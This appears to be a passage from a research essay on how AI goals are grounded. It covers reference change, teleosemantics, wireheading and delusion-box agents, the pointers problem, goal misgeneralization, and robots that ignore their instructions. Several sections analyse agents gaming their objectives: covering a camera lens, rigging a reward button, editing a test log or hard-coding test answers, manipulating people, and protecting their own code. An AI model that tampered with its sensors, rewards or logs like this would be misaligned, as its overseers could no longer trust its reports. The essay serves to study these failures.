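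Suppose an agent in 1750 had the goal of filling a cistern with water. As it learned chemistry, its description of water would change from "the clear liquid in rivers" to "H₂O", but the same buckets of liquid would satisfy the goal. Totschnig's argument shows that the agent will probably come to describe its goal differently, but not that different things will satisfy the goal, unless the new description also applies to different things.

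His example of the metre fits this reply rather well. A metal bar near Paris once defined the metre, and a 3 cm paperclip was 3 cm long both before and after scientists switched to a definition based on light. Even the phlogiston theory described something real, though badly. Joseph Priestley had made a gas that he called dephlogisticated air, which Antoine Lavoisier recognised as oxygen. The goal of collecting phlogiston became hopeless when the theory failed, but an agent with the goal of filling a flask with dephlogisticated air could have carried on, because Priestley had samples of the gas. This is a strong argument for world-linked grounding over purely structural grounding, but programming a utility function to keep referring to the same objects in a new ontology is a further problem. De Blanc and others have proposed formal methods for it.

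However, Thomasson (2003) points out in *Realism and Human Kinds* that reference can work this way for everybody only if the kind has natural boundaries that do not depend on anyone's beliefs about them. It must be possible for everyone to be ignorant of what makes something a member of the kind, or to be badly wrong about it. Water passes this test, since no one in 1750 knew its composition.

Contact with a sample may also not be enough. Thomasson notes that speakers may need at least a general concept, such as "the same species as these", because any sample belongs to many kinds at once. The liquid in the cistern is water, a cold liquid and a slightly muddy liquid. Without some equivalent of that general concept, an agent would again face Petersen's problem about the dust.

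The designer may not have wanted constant reference, either. On Twin Earth, the rivers hold a liquid that isn't H₂O but also quenches thirst. If colonists took the agent there and asked it to find water, a goal that still referred to H₂O would lead it to reject every river.

### Why paperclips are harder than water

Putnam thought that words for artifacts worked the same way. Lecture notes from the University of Washington list "pencil", "chair" and "bottle" among his examples. He argued that if pencils turned out to be organisms, they would still be pencils, because the word refers to whatever shares the nature of the normal local examples. He did not say what that nature is, but it can hardly be the material, since spoons can be made of iron, silver or gold.

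*Pencils Have a Point* (Marconi, 2013) develops an objection by the philosopher Stephen Schwartz. In the example, people discover that all pencils are alien spying devices that have never written a word, and that the aliens had deluded everyone into believing otherwise. People who still wanted to write could put graphite inside wooden cylinders, and Schwartz thinks they would say that they now had real pencils. They would keep their old description of pencils because they can make things that fit it, whereas they would revise their description of water if the samples turned out not to fit.

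Marconi argues that what persists is mainly an artifact's point, meaning its role in people's lives, which is more than its function. Pencils leave graphite on paper, but part of their point is that people can erase the marks when they change their minds. To learn this, someone would have to study the people who use pencils, not only the pencils. Similarly, an agent could measure every atom of a paperclip without learning that people like to be able to separate the pages again without leaving holes.

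If the use of the word "paperclip" depends on a point of this kind, Petersen's question has at least a partial answer. In a world without paper or people, the objects have no point for anyone. But a paperclip in a drawer that nobody ever opens is still a paperclip, and most people would probably say the same of those left in an office after everyone had died. Marconi's account doesn't establish how long an artifact's point has to last. The case seems undecided, and no hidden fact like the composition of water would decide it.

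In *Kind terms and semantic uniformity*, Bianchi objects to treating "pencil" very differently from "tiger", because this violates a principle that kind terms should work alike. Even if Bianchi is right, an agent would still need to know what shared property could make something a paperclip, as being H₂O makes something water.

Thomasson's account partly saves this view, because her test is relative to a group of people. An archaeologist can name an unfamiliar tool and be wrong about what it is, because its makers' concept already determines what counts as that kind of tool. An agent could likewise use "paperclip" for whatever its designers' concept covers, and keep learning what that is.

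*Machines learning values* (Petersen, 2020) discusses Bostrom's version of this idea. Bostrom imagines an agent whose final goal is to realise the values described in a sealed envelope. The agent can change its mind about what the envelope contains without changing its goal, because learning "changes only the AI's beliefs about the goal", as Bostrom puts it.

For paperclips, suppose the agent can burn the office paper as fuel and make 1,000 clips, or spare the paper and make 600. It gives probability *p* to the reading on which clips count only while there is paper for them to hold. The expected scores are

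$$EU(\text{burn}) = 1000(1-p), \qquad EU(\text{spare}) = 600$$

and the agent spares the paper if *p* is above 0.4. If *p* starts at 0.2, burning scores 800 and the agent burns the paper. If it first learns enough about its designers to raise *p* to 0.7, burning scores only 300 and it spares the paper. Its conduct has reversed, but it has been trying to do what they meant all along.

This is probably the best answer to Totschnig, although he could reply that "what they meant" also needs interpreting. It works only as far as the designers meant something definite. If they never considered a world without paper, and their concept has no boundary there, the envelope is blank on that point and *p* is not the probability of any fact. The agent could ask them, but they would have to decide then, since they would have no earlier answer to report. Petersen also warns that there is a fine line between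 learning which distinctions serve a goal and learning distinctions that make the goal look achieved. An agent that gets more paperclips from a generous reading has an obvious reason to do the latter.

Constant reference gives much better protection to the technical goal that Petersen mentioned as an escape, which is to make as many objects as possible of a certain alloy, shape and size. Those properties do not depend on what anyone uses the objects for, so the goal could survive a great deal of scientific change, and Totschnig's examples give little reason to expect otherwise. The goal would also settle Petersen's question, because the objects would count even if no paper were left. McFadzean similarly concedes that goals specifying an exact pattern of bits are stable, but he calls them trivial. A designer who wanted something to hold papers together could specify a stable goal of this kind,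 but only by leaving out the reason for wanting paperclips.

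## Whether a goal grounded in sensory data is about the world

An agent that makes paperclips, defined as objects of a certain alloy, shape and size, has to measure them. If its designer writes the goal in terms of the measurements, the agent can achieve it by making paperclips or by interfering with the instruments. Such a goal could be grounded in very detailed sensory data and still not be about paperclips.

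Let *o*<sub>1</sub> to *o*<sub>t</sub> be everything the agent has sensed so far, and let *s* be the actual state of the world. The designer could write either of two utility functions:

$$U_{\text{obs}}(o_1,\dots,o_t) \qquad \text{or} \qquad U_{\text{world}}(s)$$

Anything that produces the right observations satisfies a goal about sensory data, but only the right state of the world satisfies a goal about the world, whether or not the agent observes it.

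### A picture over the lens

Suppose a robot must keep a room clean and sees the room through a camera on the wall. It gets 100 points for success, minus a penalty for its actions. The penalty is 10 points for cleaning the room and 1 point for taping a photograph of a clean room over the lens.

| Action | Camera image | Room | Score under *U*<sub>obs</sub> | Score under *U*<sub>world</sub> |
|---|---|---|---|---|
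| Clean the room | Clean | Clean | 90 | 90 |
| Cover the lens | Clean | Dirty | 99 | −1 |
| Do nothing | Dirty | Dirty | 0 | 0 |

With the first utility function, the robot covers the lens without fooling itself. Its world model may include the dirty room in full detail, but the dirt doesn't affect its score.

If the photograph works only with probability *p*, covering the lens scores 100*p* − 1, and the robot cleans as long as *p* is below 0.91. A clumsy robot would clean the room every day, and nobody watching it would learn that its goal was about the camera. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) describes a chess program with the same problem. The program receives a reward of 1 for winning and −1 for losing. A moderately intelligent program would try to win, but a sufficiently intelligent one would realise that it could make its sensors report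 the maximum reward. This is called wireheading, after rats that neglected food to stimulate their brains' pleasure centres through a wire.

Adding cameras would help for a while. If covering each lens takes one unit of effort, covering eleven takes more effort than cleaning the room. But if all eleven cameras send their images through one cable, the robot may be able to replace the signal there with about as much effort as covering one lens. Richer sensory data makes deception harder, but it doesn't make the goal about the room.

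Everitt and Hutter compare this with the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, which gives people the most pleasant delusions but makes them useless to the real world. An agent that maximises reward would enter the machine, while one with a utility function over states of the world would not.

### Flies, dark specks and patterns on the retina

Philosophers call a version of this the problem of distal content. A signal in the brain may be about a distant object, but the object affects the brain only through a chain of nearer events, and the signal carries information about those too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of seeing a chair across the room. People must represent the chair and not the light it reflects, because otherwise they would not walk over and sit on it.

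Measuring information does not solve the problem. If a fly affects a frog's signal only through the frog's retina, then

$$I(\text{signal};\text{retina}) \ge I(\text{signal};\text{fly})$$

so the nearer event always does at least as well. Armstrong's thermostat, whose reading carried more information about the current in a wire than about the room, is an example of this. Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, argue more generally that theories relying only on information attribute content at the wrong distance.

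The philosopher Fred Dretske used the example of ocean bacteria that contain tiny magnets. The magnets pull them towards magnetic north, which takes them down into the low-oxygen sediment where they can live. Someone holding a bar magnet nearby can lead them up to their deaths. If the magnets' function is to indicate low oxygen, they misrepresent the water in this case, but if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, they are still accurate. Evolution favoured the magnets for doing both, because the bacteria reached the sediment by following the field.

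A second sense would not show that the bacteria's signal is about anything beyond the stimuli they detect. If they could also detect darkness, the signal might mean "magnetic north or reduced light", much as a goal based on eleven cameras might be about eleven images. Dretske suggested in 1986 that a creature's signal can be about a distant thing if the creature can keep learning new ways to detect it, because then no fixed list of nearer stimuli could be what the signal means. Barry Loewer objected that the list is complete once the creature dies and stops learning.

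Coelho Mollo and Millière's requirement of a selected function comes from teleosemantics, a family of theories on which a signal is about whatever evolution, learning or some other process selected it to track. The standard example is a frog that shoots out its tongue at small, dark, moving things, which in its pond are often flies. Bergman (2021), in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, explains that selection rules out some interpretations of the frog's signal. BB pellets can set off the signal, but snapping at them never helped a frog survive, so the signal is not about pellets. Selection less easily determines whether the signal means "fly", "food" or "small, dark, moving thing", because frogs responded to dark specks in order to catch flies, and caught flies in order to eat.

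Ruth Millikan works out what the frog's signal means by looking at the part of the frog that uses it. Snapping in response to the signal helped frogs only when there was something to eat, so she concludes that the signal means frog food. Karen Neander looks instead at the visual system, which produces the signal. Because the visual system cannot detect nutrition, evolution cannot have selected it for doing so, and she concludes that the signal means something small, dark and moving.

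Both answers face objections. Neander points out that a male hoverfly's chase led to descendants only if the female was fertile and lived long enough to lay eggs. Millikan's method therefore seems to imply that a male makes a mistake if he chases a female that a bat is about to eat. Neander, in turn, has to explain why the frog's signal is not about the pattern on its retina. She answers that the visual system responded to the pattern as a means of responding to the speck, not the other way round. Bergman reports that many critics think this answer fails.

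He suggests accepting that there is sometimes no fact about which candidate is right, just as there may be no fact about exactly when a man becomes bald. His evidence is that there is no agreement about what a correct theory should say about the frog. He also thinks the problem need not extend to states that take part in reasoning, such as human beliefs and desires.

That may be an acceptable conclusion about frogs, since the candidates mostly occur together in an ordinary pond. It is less acceptable for a designer, because an agent may be able to separate them and have a reason to do so. For example, a clean room and an image of a clean room occurred together until the robot found the tape.

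Deciding that the goal is about the world might not help the designer either. Paul Pietroski imagined colour-blind creatures called kimu, some of which inherit a mutation that makes them respond to red and enjoy it. They climb a hill each morning to see the sunrise, and so avoid the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. Millikan accepts that on her theory the kimu's inner state represents that there are fewer snorf in that direction, since that is why evolution preserved it. But if someone planted a red flag among the snorf, the kimu would eagerly go towards it. A designer could agree with Millikan that the kimu had been seeking safety and still lose them all to the snorf.

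In *Teleosemantics!* (2023), the AI safety researcher Abram Demski adopts a version of teleosemantics in which a symbol means what it "has been optimized to accurately reflect". On this view, a map is about a territory because the mapmaker adjusted the map to fit. Mutual information cannot explain this, because the territory carries as much information about the map as the map does about the territory. The optimising does not have to happen over generations. In *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, Demski considers a person who forms by chance in a swamp, with no evolutionary history. He would still say that this person's thoughts have meaning, because aiming at accuracy explains them well, just as wanting to win explains a chess grandmaster's moves.

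Under Demski's definition, a goal defined on observations can undermine the grounding of those observations. The camera's image is about the room because people designed and installed the camera to show the room accurately. A robot that maximises *U*<sub>obs</sub> selects images in which the room looks clean. As the robot gains control over the image, accuracy explains less of what the image shows, so the image gradually stops being about the room. Demski draws a similar distinction between someone who chooses words because they are accurate and someone who chooses them to make a listener believe something.

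### Agents that control their inputs

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, studied this problem using idealised agents with unlimited computing power. Each agent has access to a "delusion box", which stands for any means of changing its own inputs. Observations from the real environment pass through a function *d* before they reach the agent, and the agent can program *d* however it likes. At first the box changes nothing. Ring and Orseau argue, mostly without full proofs, that three of their four kinds of agent will end up using it.

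One agent maximises a reward between 0 and 1 that arrives as part of its observations. Let *P* be its probability that the box exists, and *r̄* the average reward it expects if it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least *P*, since the agent can set the reward to 1. Leaving it alone is worth at most *P r̄* + (1 − *P*). The agent will therefore use the box, at the latest, when

$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

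This happens at a probability of two thirds if honest work earns 0.5 on average, and at about 0.91 if it earns 0.9. An agent that does well honestly needs stronger evidence, but it can become almost certain by exploring.

Another agent has a goal instead of a reward, and each step it takes to reach the goal halves the value of getting there. Ring and Orseau define success by the agent's observations, so the agent can also succeed by using the box to produce the right ones. If the real task takes ten steps and the box takes four, the agent will use the box once it thinks the chance that the box exists is more than 1 in 64. A third agent, which tries to predict its observations, uses the box to make them predictable.

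The exception is an agent that tries to learn as much as possible about its environment. It avoids constant use of the box because it would learn little from observations it had programmed itself. A utility function based on observations therefore doesn't always lead to tampering. But this agent is of limited use to anyone who wants a clean room, since it would clean the room only if it would learn something by doing so.

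Tampering may not make an agent passive. Ring and Orseau also consider environments that can rewrite the agent's program. In a simplified case, they argue that the best reward-maximising agent behaves exactly like one whose only aim is to keep its own code intact. Once the agent has fixed its reward at 1, only losing its code could lower that reward.

Scoring the agent's whole history may not solve the problem. The forum post *a utility maximizing varient of aixi* discusses a proposal to do this for AIXI, a theoretical reward-maximising agent. The post objects that a function of everything the agent has done and observed still covers only what the agent can see, not the world outside it.

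### Scoring a model of the world

The objection is partly right, but no agent can consult the state of the world except through its senses. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* accepts this and has the agent use its history as evidence. The agent first learns a model *q* of its environment from its history *h* of actions and observations. It then considers each sequence *z* of hidden states that the environment might have gone through, and weights the utility of each by its probability:

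$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h,q)\,u_q(h,z)$$

In the camera example, the history now includes the action of taping a photograph to the lens. If the robot thought there was a 5% chance the room was clean, it still thinks so after covering the lens, and the action scores 5 − 1 = 4. If cleaning would make the robot 98% sure the room is clean, cleaning scores 98 − 10 = 88. So a function of the history can be about the room, as long as it uses the image as evidence and doesn't score the image itself.

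Hibbard took the idea from his own motives. His dogs were out of sight, but he believed they were resting in the kitchen and was content that they were reasonably happy. He judged their happiness by his model of them. He would avoid delusions that stopped him from knowing how they were, although he might watch a film, which he knows is make-believe.

He supports the proposal with two small examples. In one, the environment has three yes-or-no variables that follow a fixed pattern, except for a 1% chance of a disturbance at each step. The agent can see two of them and scores a point whenever it guesses the third correctly. It could replace what it sees with anything, but it would then miss the disturbances and guess less accurately, so it doesn't alter its inputs.

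In the other example, the agent has to predict a variable that it normally observes directly. The variable takes a random value every fourth step and otherwise stays the same. With accurate observations, the agent is right on three steps out of four and half the time on the remaining one, an average of 0.875. If it kept replacing its observations, the average would fall to 0.5.

This agent also learns that the variable differs from its observation. When it replaces the observation for a step or two and then stops, the old value returns, so something other than the observation must have stored it. A robot could learn this by taking the photograph off the lens and finding the mess still there. Its model would then need separate entries for the room and the image, so a goal could be about the room.

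These examples are not a proof about agents in general. Hibbard proves that an agent will not rewrite its utility function into one that rewards delusion, but he assumes that the environment cannot read or alter the agent's program, an assumption Ring and Orseau do not make. He also notes that in an environment without randomness, an agent with an accurate model would no longer need to observe it. The agent would then have no reason to protect its camera, though it would also gain nothing by covering the lens.

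The larger assumption is that the designer's specification will match the right part of the learned model. In the first example, the specification is "the environment variable that is not observed", which works only because there is exactly one. Hibbard says that a designer can write the utility function directly if the environment is fully known, as in chess, and cannot write a model-based one if nothing is known. The physical world is somewhere in between. He allows specifications to include text, sounds and images, and assumes that some algorithm will match them to the model. But if a designer supplied a picture of a clean room, the algorithm might match it to pictures of clean rooms instead of the rooms themselves.

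### Learning the goal from evidence

Hibbard's paper also describes Daniel Dewey's 2011 argument that agents trained by reward would change their surroundings to collect it, whether or not they did what their designers wanted. Dewey proposed giving an agent many possible utility functions, each with a probability that depends on what the agent has observed. Like Bostrom's agent with the sealed envelope, this agent tries to maximise the true function without knowing which it is.

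Everitt and Hutter show that this can fail if the agent can influence the evidence. Suppose the designer presses a button to reward the robot, and the robot treats each reward as evidence of how much the designer values the current state of the room. If the robot rigs the button and receives the maximum reward in a dirty room, it concludes that the designer must value dirty rooms. Everitt and Hutter prove that such an agent assigns every action the same value as an ordinary reward-maximiser would, so treating the reward as evidence does not by itself change the agent's choices.

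Their solution compares two predictions. *B*(*r* | *s*) is the probability that the agent will observe reward *r* in state *s*, and *C*(*r* | *s*) is the probability, given its beliefs about the true utility function, that the state is really worth *r*. The agent may take only actions for which

$$B(r \mid s) = C(r \mid s)$$

for every reward and every state that the action might lead to. With a rigged button, the robot is certain to observe a reward of 1, so *B* is 1. If it thinks there is only a 10% chance that the designer would value a dirty room that highly, *C* is 0.1, and it may not rig the button. Among the permitted actions, the agent's choice depends only on the states they lead to and its current beliefs about the utility function.

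Everitt and Hutter illustrate the principle with a fridge. Deciding to look inside should not make someone more confident that it contains milk, but seeing milk should. Rigging the button is like opening the fridge while holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes.

This solution is clever because the designer does not have to list the ways of tampering. But it requires the two predictions to agree whenever the reward signal is working properly. Everitt and Hutter leave open how to specify beliefs about the utility function that reliably meet this condition, and their analysis covers only a single action followed by a single reward.

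### The pointers problem

Even an agent that never tampered with the evidence would have to work out what people's wishes are about. John Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, imagines an AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. In some of these worlds, a genocide is taking place in an obscure country. The person gives a low rank to the few worlds whose pictures include mass graves, mostly in news reports, but doesn't notice the genocide in the others. The AI may conclude that the person prefers genocides to stay out of the news.

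Someone who wants there to be no genocide wants this whether or not anyone takes a picture of it. Wentworth argues that human values mostly depend on latent variables, which are things people infer rather than sense directly, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness. Someone may want a friend who went missing ten years ago to be living happily, yet never find out whether the friend is. People's choices can't reveal everything they value, because they also value the happiness of strangers whom their actions will never affect.

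A utility function over human observations would be wrong, but a function over the positions of every particle is not obviously right either. People had values long before anyone had heard of quantum fields. The variables they care about belong to their own models of the world, and some of these variables may not correspond to anything real. For example, ghosts don't exist, but someone who values their happiness wants them to actually be happy, and doesn't just want to believe that they are.

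Wentworth's pointers problem is to find which things in the world, if any, correspond to the variables in a person's model, and to say what "correspond" means. An AI that used the person's model might make bad predictions, but if it used its own model, the person's variables might not be defined in it. Wentworth is more hopeful about concepts like "tree". Trees form a recurring pattern, and examining one gives information about others, so even an alien with a very different model could recognise the pattern. Paperclips probably form such a pattern too. "Clean" is harder, since a surgeon and a teenager may disagree widely about what counts as clean.

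Wentworth does not claim to solve the problem. He treats the person as an ideal reasoner who maximises expected utility and is sharply separate from the world. These assumptions are unrealistic, but they strengthen the argument, because the difficulty then cannot come from human irrationality.

In a comment on the post, Demski objects to imposing a general method of translation from outside. People have a lot of experience with valuing things that turn out not to exist, and he thinks an AI should learn how they would want it to handle such cases, and also learn from their beliefs. If an AI believed the moon was made of blue cheese and the person it worked for did not trust that belief, the person would have reason to distrust its plans even if its utility function were perfect. Human beliefs are often poor, so Demski would use the ones people endorse on reflection. That seems sensible, though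 identifying those beliefs may be about as hard as the original problem.

A follow-up, also called *The Pointers Problem*, separates these difficulties from the incentive to tamper. Even if an AI could learn people's values and translate them into its own model, telling it to maximise those values while it was still uncertain about them could give it a reason to manipulate people. Everitt and Hutter's restriction on actions addresses a similar problem.

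### Wrong reference or wrong specification

An agent can satisfy a check without doing the task even if its goal is about the world. Ring and Orseau mention a robot that is rewarded for moving forward and avoiding obstacles, and soon learns to do both by turning in circles. The robot is moving, and its sensors may be accurate. Its designer specified the wrong goal, and could correct this by rewarding the robot for reaching places it has not visited.

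If the cleaning robot's goal could mention only camera images, rewording the goal would not help the designer, because a good enough photograph of a clean room would fit any description of the image that a clean room would produce. The designer has to make the utility function depend on something other than the image, as Hibbard does.

Mistaken beliefs can produce failures that look similar. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard imagines mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer and shooting himself while trying to dry his hair. His goal was about his hair, and he did not want to change that goal, but he needed to examine the pistol more closely to correct his mistake.

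It may be hard to tell from a result which kind of failure has occurred. Suppose a programmer asks an agent for a program that sorts lists, and accepts it if a log shows that ten tests passed. The agent could write a program that just stores the ten correct answers, in which case the tests really pass and the programmer should have specified sorting. Or, if its goal is only about what the log shows, the agent could edit the log. The log would look the same in both cases. Running the ten tests again would expose the edited log, but only a new test would expose the stored answers.

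## Whether grounding in examples settles what to do in new situations

Examples that teach an agent its goal can fail to show whether it has learned that goal, just as rerunning the same tests can fail to show that a program has only stored the answers. For instance, Armstrong's network from *Bridging syntax and semantics, empirically* saw only black cats and white dogs, so those examples can't show whether it learned to distinguish the animals by species or by colour.

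Suppose the network has to output 1 for the black cats and 0 for the white dogs. The training pictures include no white cats or black dogs, so four rules fit them perfectly: "cat", "black", "cat and black", and "cat or black". This is underdetermination, in which several goals fit the evidence equally well.

More pictures of the same kind would not help. Both "cat" and "black" predict every label in the data *D* correctly, so Bayes' rule leaves the odds between them where they started:

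$$\frac{P(\text{cat}\mid D)}{P(\text{black}\mid D)}=\frac{P(D\mid \text{cat})}{P(D\mid \text{black})}\cdot\frac{P(\text{cat})}{P(\text{black})}=1\cdot\frac{P(\text{cat})}{P(\text{black})}$$

A million pictures give the same odds as ten, and more detailed pictures can make things worse. If the pictures also show that every cat was indoors and every dog outdoors, training covers only two of the eight possible combinations, and the number of rules that fit the training pictures rises from 4 to 64.

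Nelson Goodman made the general point in the 1950s with the invented word "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the same emeralds seem to support both the prediction that later ones will be green and the prediction that they will be blue. In 1982 Kripke raised a similar problem about meaning. Imagine someone who has only ever added numbers below 57. Their answers fit addition, but they also fit "quus", which agrees with addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. The answer to 68 + 57 is 125 if they meant plus and 5 if they meant quus. Kripke asked what fact about the person makes it true that they meant plus, and their past answers cannot be that fact because they fit both.

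Lewis's preference for natural properties would exclude grue and quus, which nobody is tempted to adopt. It helps less in choosing between "cat" and "black", because neither is contrived. A network shown a white cat will still give some output, which depends on its inductive bias. This is the tendency of its design and training to favour some rules over others that fit equally well. A designer can find out by experiment which rules the network favours.

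### Agents that ran past the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on simple video games, then tested them in situations that differed from training. In CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and earns a reward for reaching a coin, avoiding enemies and obstacles on the way. The agent saw the pixels on the screen, and the levels varied a great deal, but in training the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the experimenters put coins in random places, the agent generally ran past them to the end of the level.

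Goal misgeneralization occurs when a trained agent competently pursues the wrong goal in a new situation, although that goal and the right one agreed in training. In this case, the reward was correct, since the agent had earned it only by touching a coin.

A success rate can hide the problem. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin moved. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, only slightly more than the 55.50% for a program that just kept moving right and jumping at random, because coins were often in that program's path.

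When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in only 2% of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for the coin in new levels. The coin may not even have to move far. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication in which an agent that had seen coins throughout the last 20% of the level went on to find them anywhere.

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the agent still went to that corner. They then varied the cheese's position during training within a region around the corner, and the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

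In a second maze the reward was a yellow line in a random place, so the agent could not rely on location. When the experimenters then offered a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, the agent chose the gem 89% of the time. A follow-up, *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), notes that this is a mistake only if the designer wanted lines rather than yellow things. The history of selection does not settle which goal is the right one, because training rewarded the agent for reaching something that was both yellow and a line, much as evolution rewarded frogs for catching things that were both dark specks and food.

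Such an agent may not even have a single goal. The CoinRun agent had one part that chose moves and another that estimated how much reward to expect. The estimates were highest at the end wall, and adding a coin did not discernibly change them. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the agent reached it 114 times and went straight through every time, leaving the place its estimates rated highest. The part that estimated reward had learned something like "be at the wall", while the part that chose moves had learned something like "move right".

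Those descriptions are also guesses from limited evidence. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, ask how anyone could distinguish an agent with a certain goal from one whose goal has an extra condition. A mouse that runs to cheese might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. They conclude that there is no objective measure of goal-directedness. That seems too strong, since the permeable wall did distinguish between two possible goals, but each such test leaves other goals that would also fit the behavior.

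Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to collect keys and open chests, rewarding it only for opening chests. There were twice as many chests as keys in training. When they reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect every key, including those it had no use for. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues found similar behaviour in a language model. GPT-OSS-20B drifted towards a key in mazes without any door to unlock, though it still reached its goal in 98.9% of them.

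### Finding the cases that matter

The 2% that was enough in CoinRun is not a general threshold. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) varied the share of training levels that separated the intended goal from a misleading cue, from 0.001% to 10%. With ordinary training, a mouse that usually found cheese in the corner learned to seek the cheese only when about 10% of the mazes had it elsewhere. A task with keys and chests also needed about 10%. When the misleading cue was a dish that usually sat beside the cheese, about 1% was enough.

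They also proved that if the share of levels that distinguish the right goal from the wrong one is no larger than the shortfall that training tolerates, some policy that pursues the wrong goal will count as good enough. For example, if reaching the cheese is worth 1 and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of mazes, a mouse that always goes to the corner averages about 0.99, while a perfect mouse averages 1. Training that stops once the average is within 0.01 of the best possible may stop with the corner-seeking mouse.

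Their remedy is to change what training minimises. An agent's regret in a level is the gap between the best achievable score and its own:

$$\text{regret}(\pi,\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi',\theta)-V(\pi,\theta)$$

Here π is the agent's policy, θ is the level and *V* is the average score. An adversary looks for the levels with the greatest regret, and the agent trains on those. The corner-seeking mouse has a regret of 1 in a maze with the cheese elsewhere, so the adversary will choose such mazes even if they were rare at first. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an agent whose worst regret is within ε of the minimum will score within ε of the best possible under any mixture of the levels.

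The practical versions are less reliable than the theorem. All of them worked in the cheese-in-the-corner mazes when 1% of the mazes were informative. The most flexible adversary, which could also edit levels, worked with any share of informative levels above zero if the experimenters gave it the exact best score for each level. When it had to estimate that score from the agent's past results, it did worse than ordinary training in the task with keys and chests.

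This makes progress on rare cases without requiring the designer to guess what the wrong goal will be. The reward must still be correct in every level the adversary finds. In the cats and dogs example, an adversary could produce a picture of a white cat, but somebody would have to label it.

### A number, a sentence or a video

In the games, the agent received a reward and had to work out the goal. A robot's designer can instead tell the robot which task to do and choose the form of the instruction. In *BC-Z*, Jang, Irpan and colleagues (2022) collected 25,877 demonstrations of 100 tasks, such as wiping surfaces and placing objects, and trained robot arms to imitate them. They compared specifying the task with an arbitrary number, a sentence, and a video of a person doing it.

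| What the robot received | Success on trained tasks | Success on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Task number | 42% | Not possible |
| Sentence | 40% | 32% |
| Video of a person | 24% | 4% |

The robot did as well on familiar tasks when its goal was a number as when it was a sentence. Someone who thinks G0037 is a perfectly good goal would expect this, because the robot only needed to know which of its trained tasks to repeat. Sentences had an advantage on new tasks because a network already trained on text turned each one into a list of 512 numbers, giving similar lists to sentences with related meanings. The robot could therefore treat a new sentence as a variation on old ones, whereas a new task number doesn't show which trained tasks the new task resembles.

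This is quite good evidence that relations between symbols help an agent in new situations. The poor video results are weaker evidence against sensory grounding, because the sentence network benefited from earlier training, whereas the video network learned from 18,726 clips and tended to rely on how the objects were arranged at the start. Jang and colleagues improved the video network by also training it to predict the list of numbers for the matching sentence. They did not test a still picture of the finished task, which might have been easier to use than a video of a person's arm.

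### Robots that ignore the instruction

Many later robots run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The usual test is LIBERO, a collection of simulated tabletop tasks on which the best models succeed more than 95% of the time. A goal such as "pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket" seems well grounded, because the sentence has a rich structure and the robot can see the bottle.

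Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, replaced that sentence with "xxx", and the robot made almost the same movements. When they took the bottle away, the robot reached for where it had been and closed its gripper on air. When they put alphabet soup there, the robot picked up the soup. They point out that LIBERO's test tasks are its training tasks with the objects moved very slightly, so a robot can do well by remembering movements. Under larger changes, success rates above 90% fell as low as zero.

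Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, found that rewording the instruction did less harm than most other disturbances. To test whether this reflected a good understanding of language, they changed "pick up the alphabet soup" to "pick up the tomato sauce" with both items in view. Success fell almost to zero, and the robots tended to keep picking up the soup.

Several groups followed this up in 2026. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, removed the instruction altogether and measured how often three models still completed the task. The results for two of them show how much depends on the scene:

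| Model | Instruction | Spatial tasks | Object tasks | Goal tasks | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | Given | 97.6% | 98.4% | 97.9% | 94.5% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Removed | 83.2% | 98.2% | 10.0% | 85.0% |
| π0.5 | Given | 98.8% | 98.2% | 98.0% | 92.4% |
| π0.5 | Removed | 68.2% | 56.6% | 10.2% | 71.6% |

The goal tasks all share one scene, so the words are almost the only indication of what the robot should do, and both models fail without them. In the other groups, the scene often shows which task is meant. Fei and colleagues had reported a significant drop for OpenVLA-OFT only on long tasks. That is hard to reconcile with these figures, which make more sense given that the goal tasks share a scene.

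When Fang and colleagues gave π0.5 a new instruction in a familiar scene, it did the new task 13.2% of the time and the old one 60.9% of the time. Taking the old task's object off the table raised the models' average success at the new spatial tasks from about 20% to about 40%. In *LangGap*, Hou and Zhao (2026) found that π0.5 did fairly well with some changes of object but failed in all 260 attempts when the instruction named a different place to put the object.

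In *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026), the robot model π0.5 did a task in 86.7% of trials when told to do it, and in 96.7% of 30 trials when told "do not" followed by the task. The instruction had little effect on what the robot did, even though a simple classifier reading the late layers of each language-capable model could identify the kind of instruction more than 99% of the time. Instructions mattered more for another model, SmolVLA, which failed all 500 attempts without one and succeeded in 11 of 12 with the right one.

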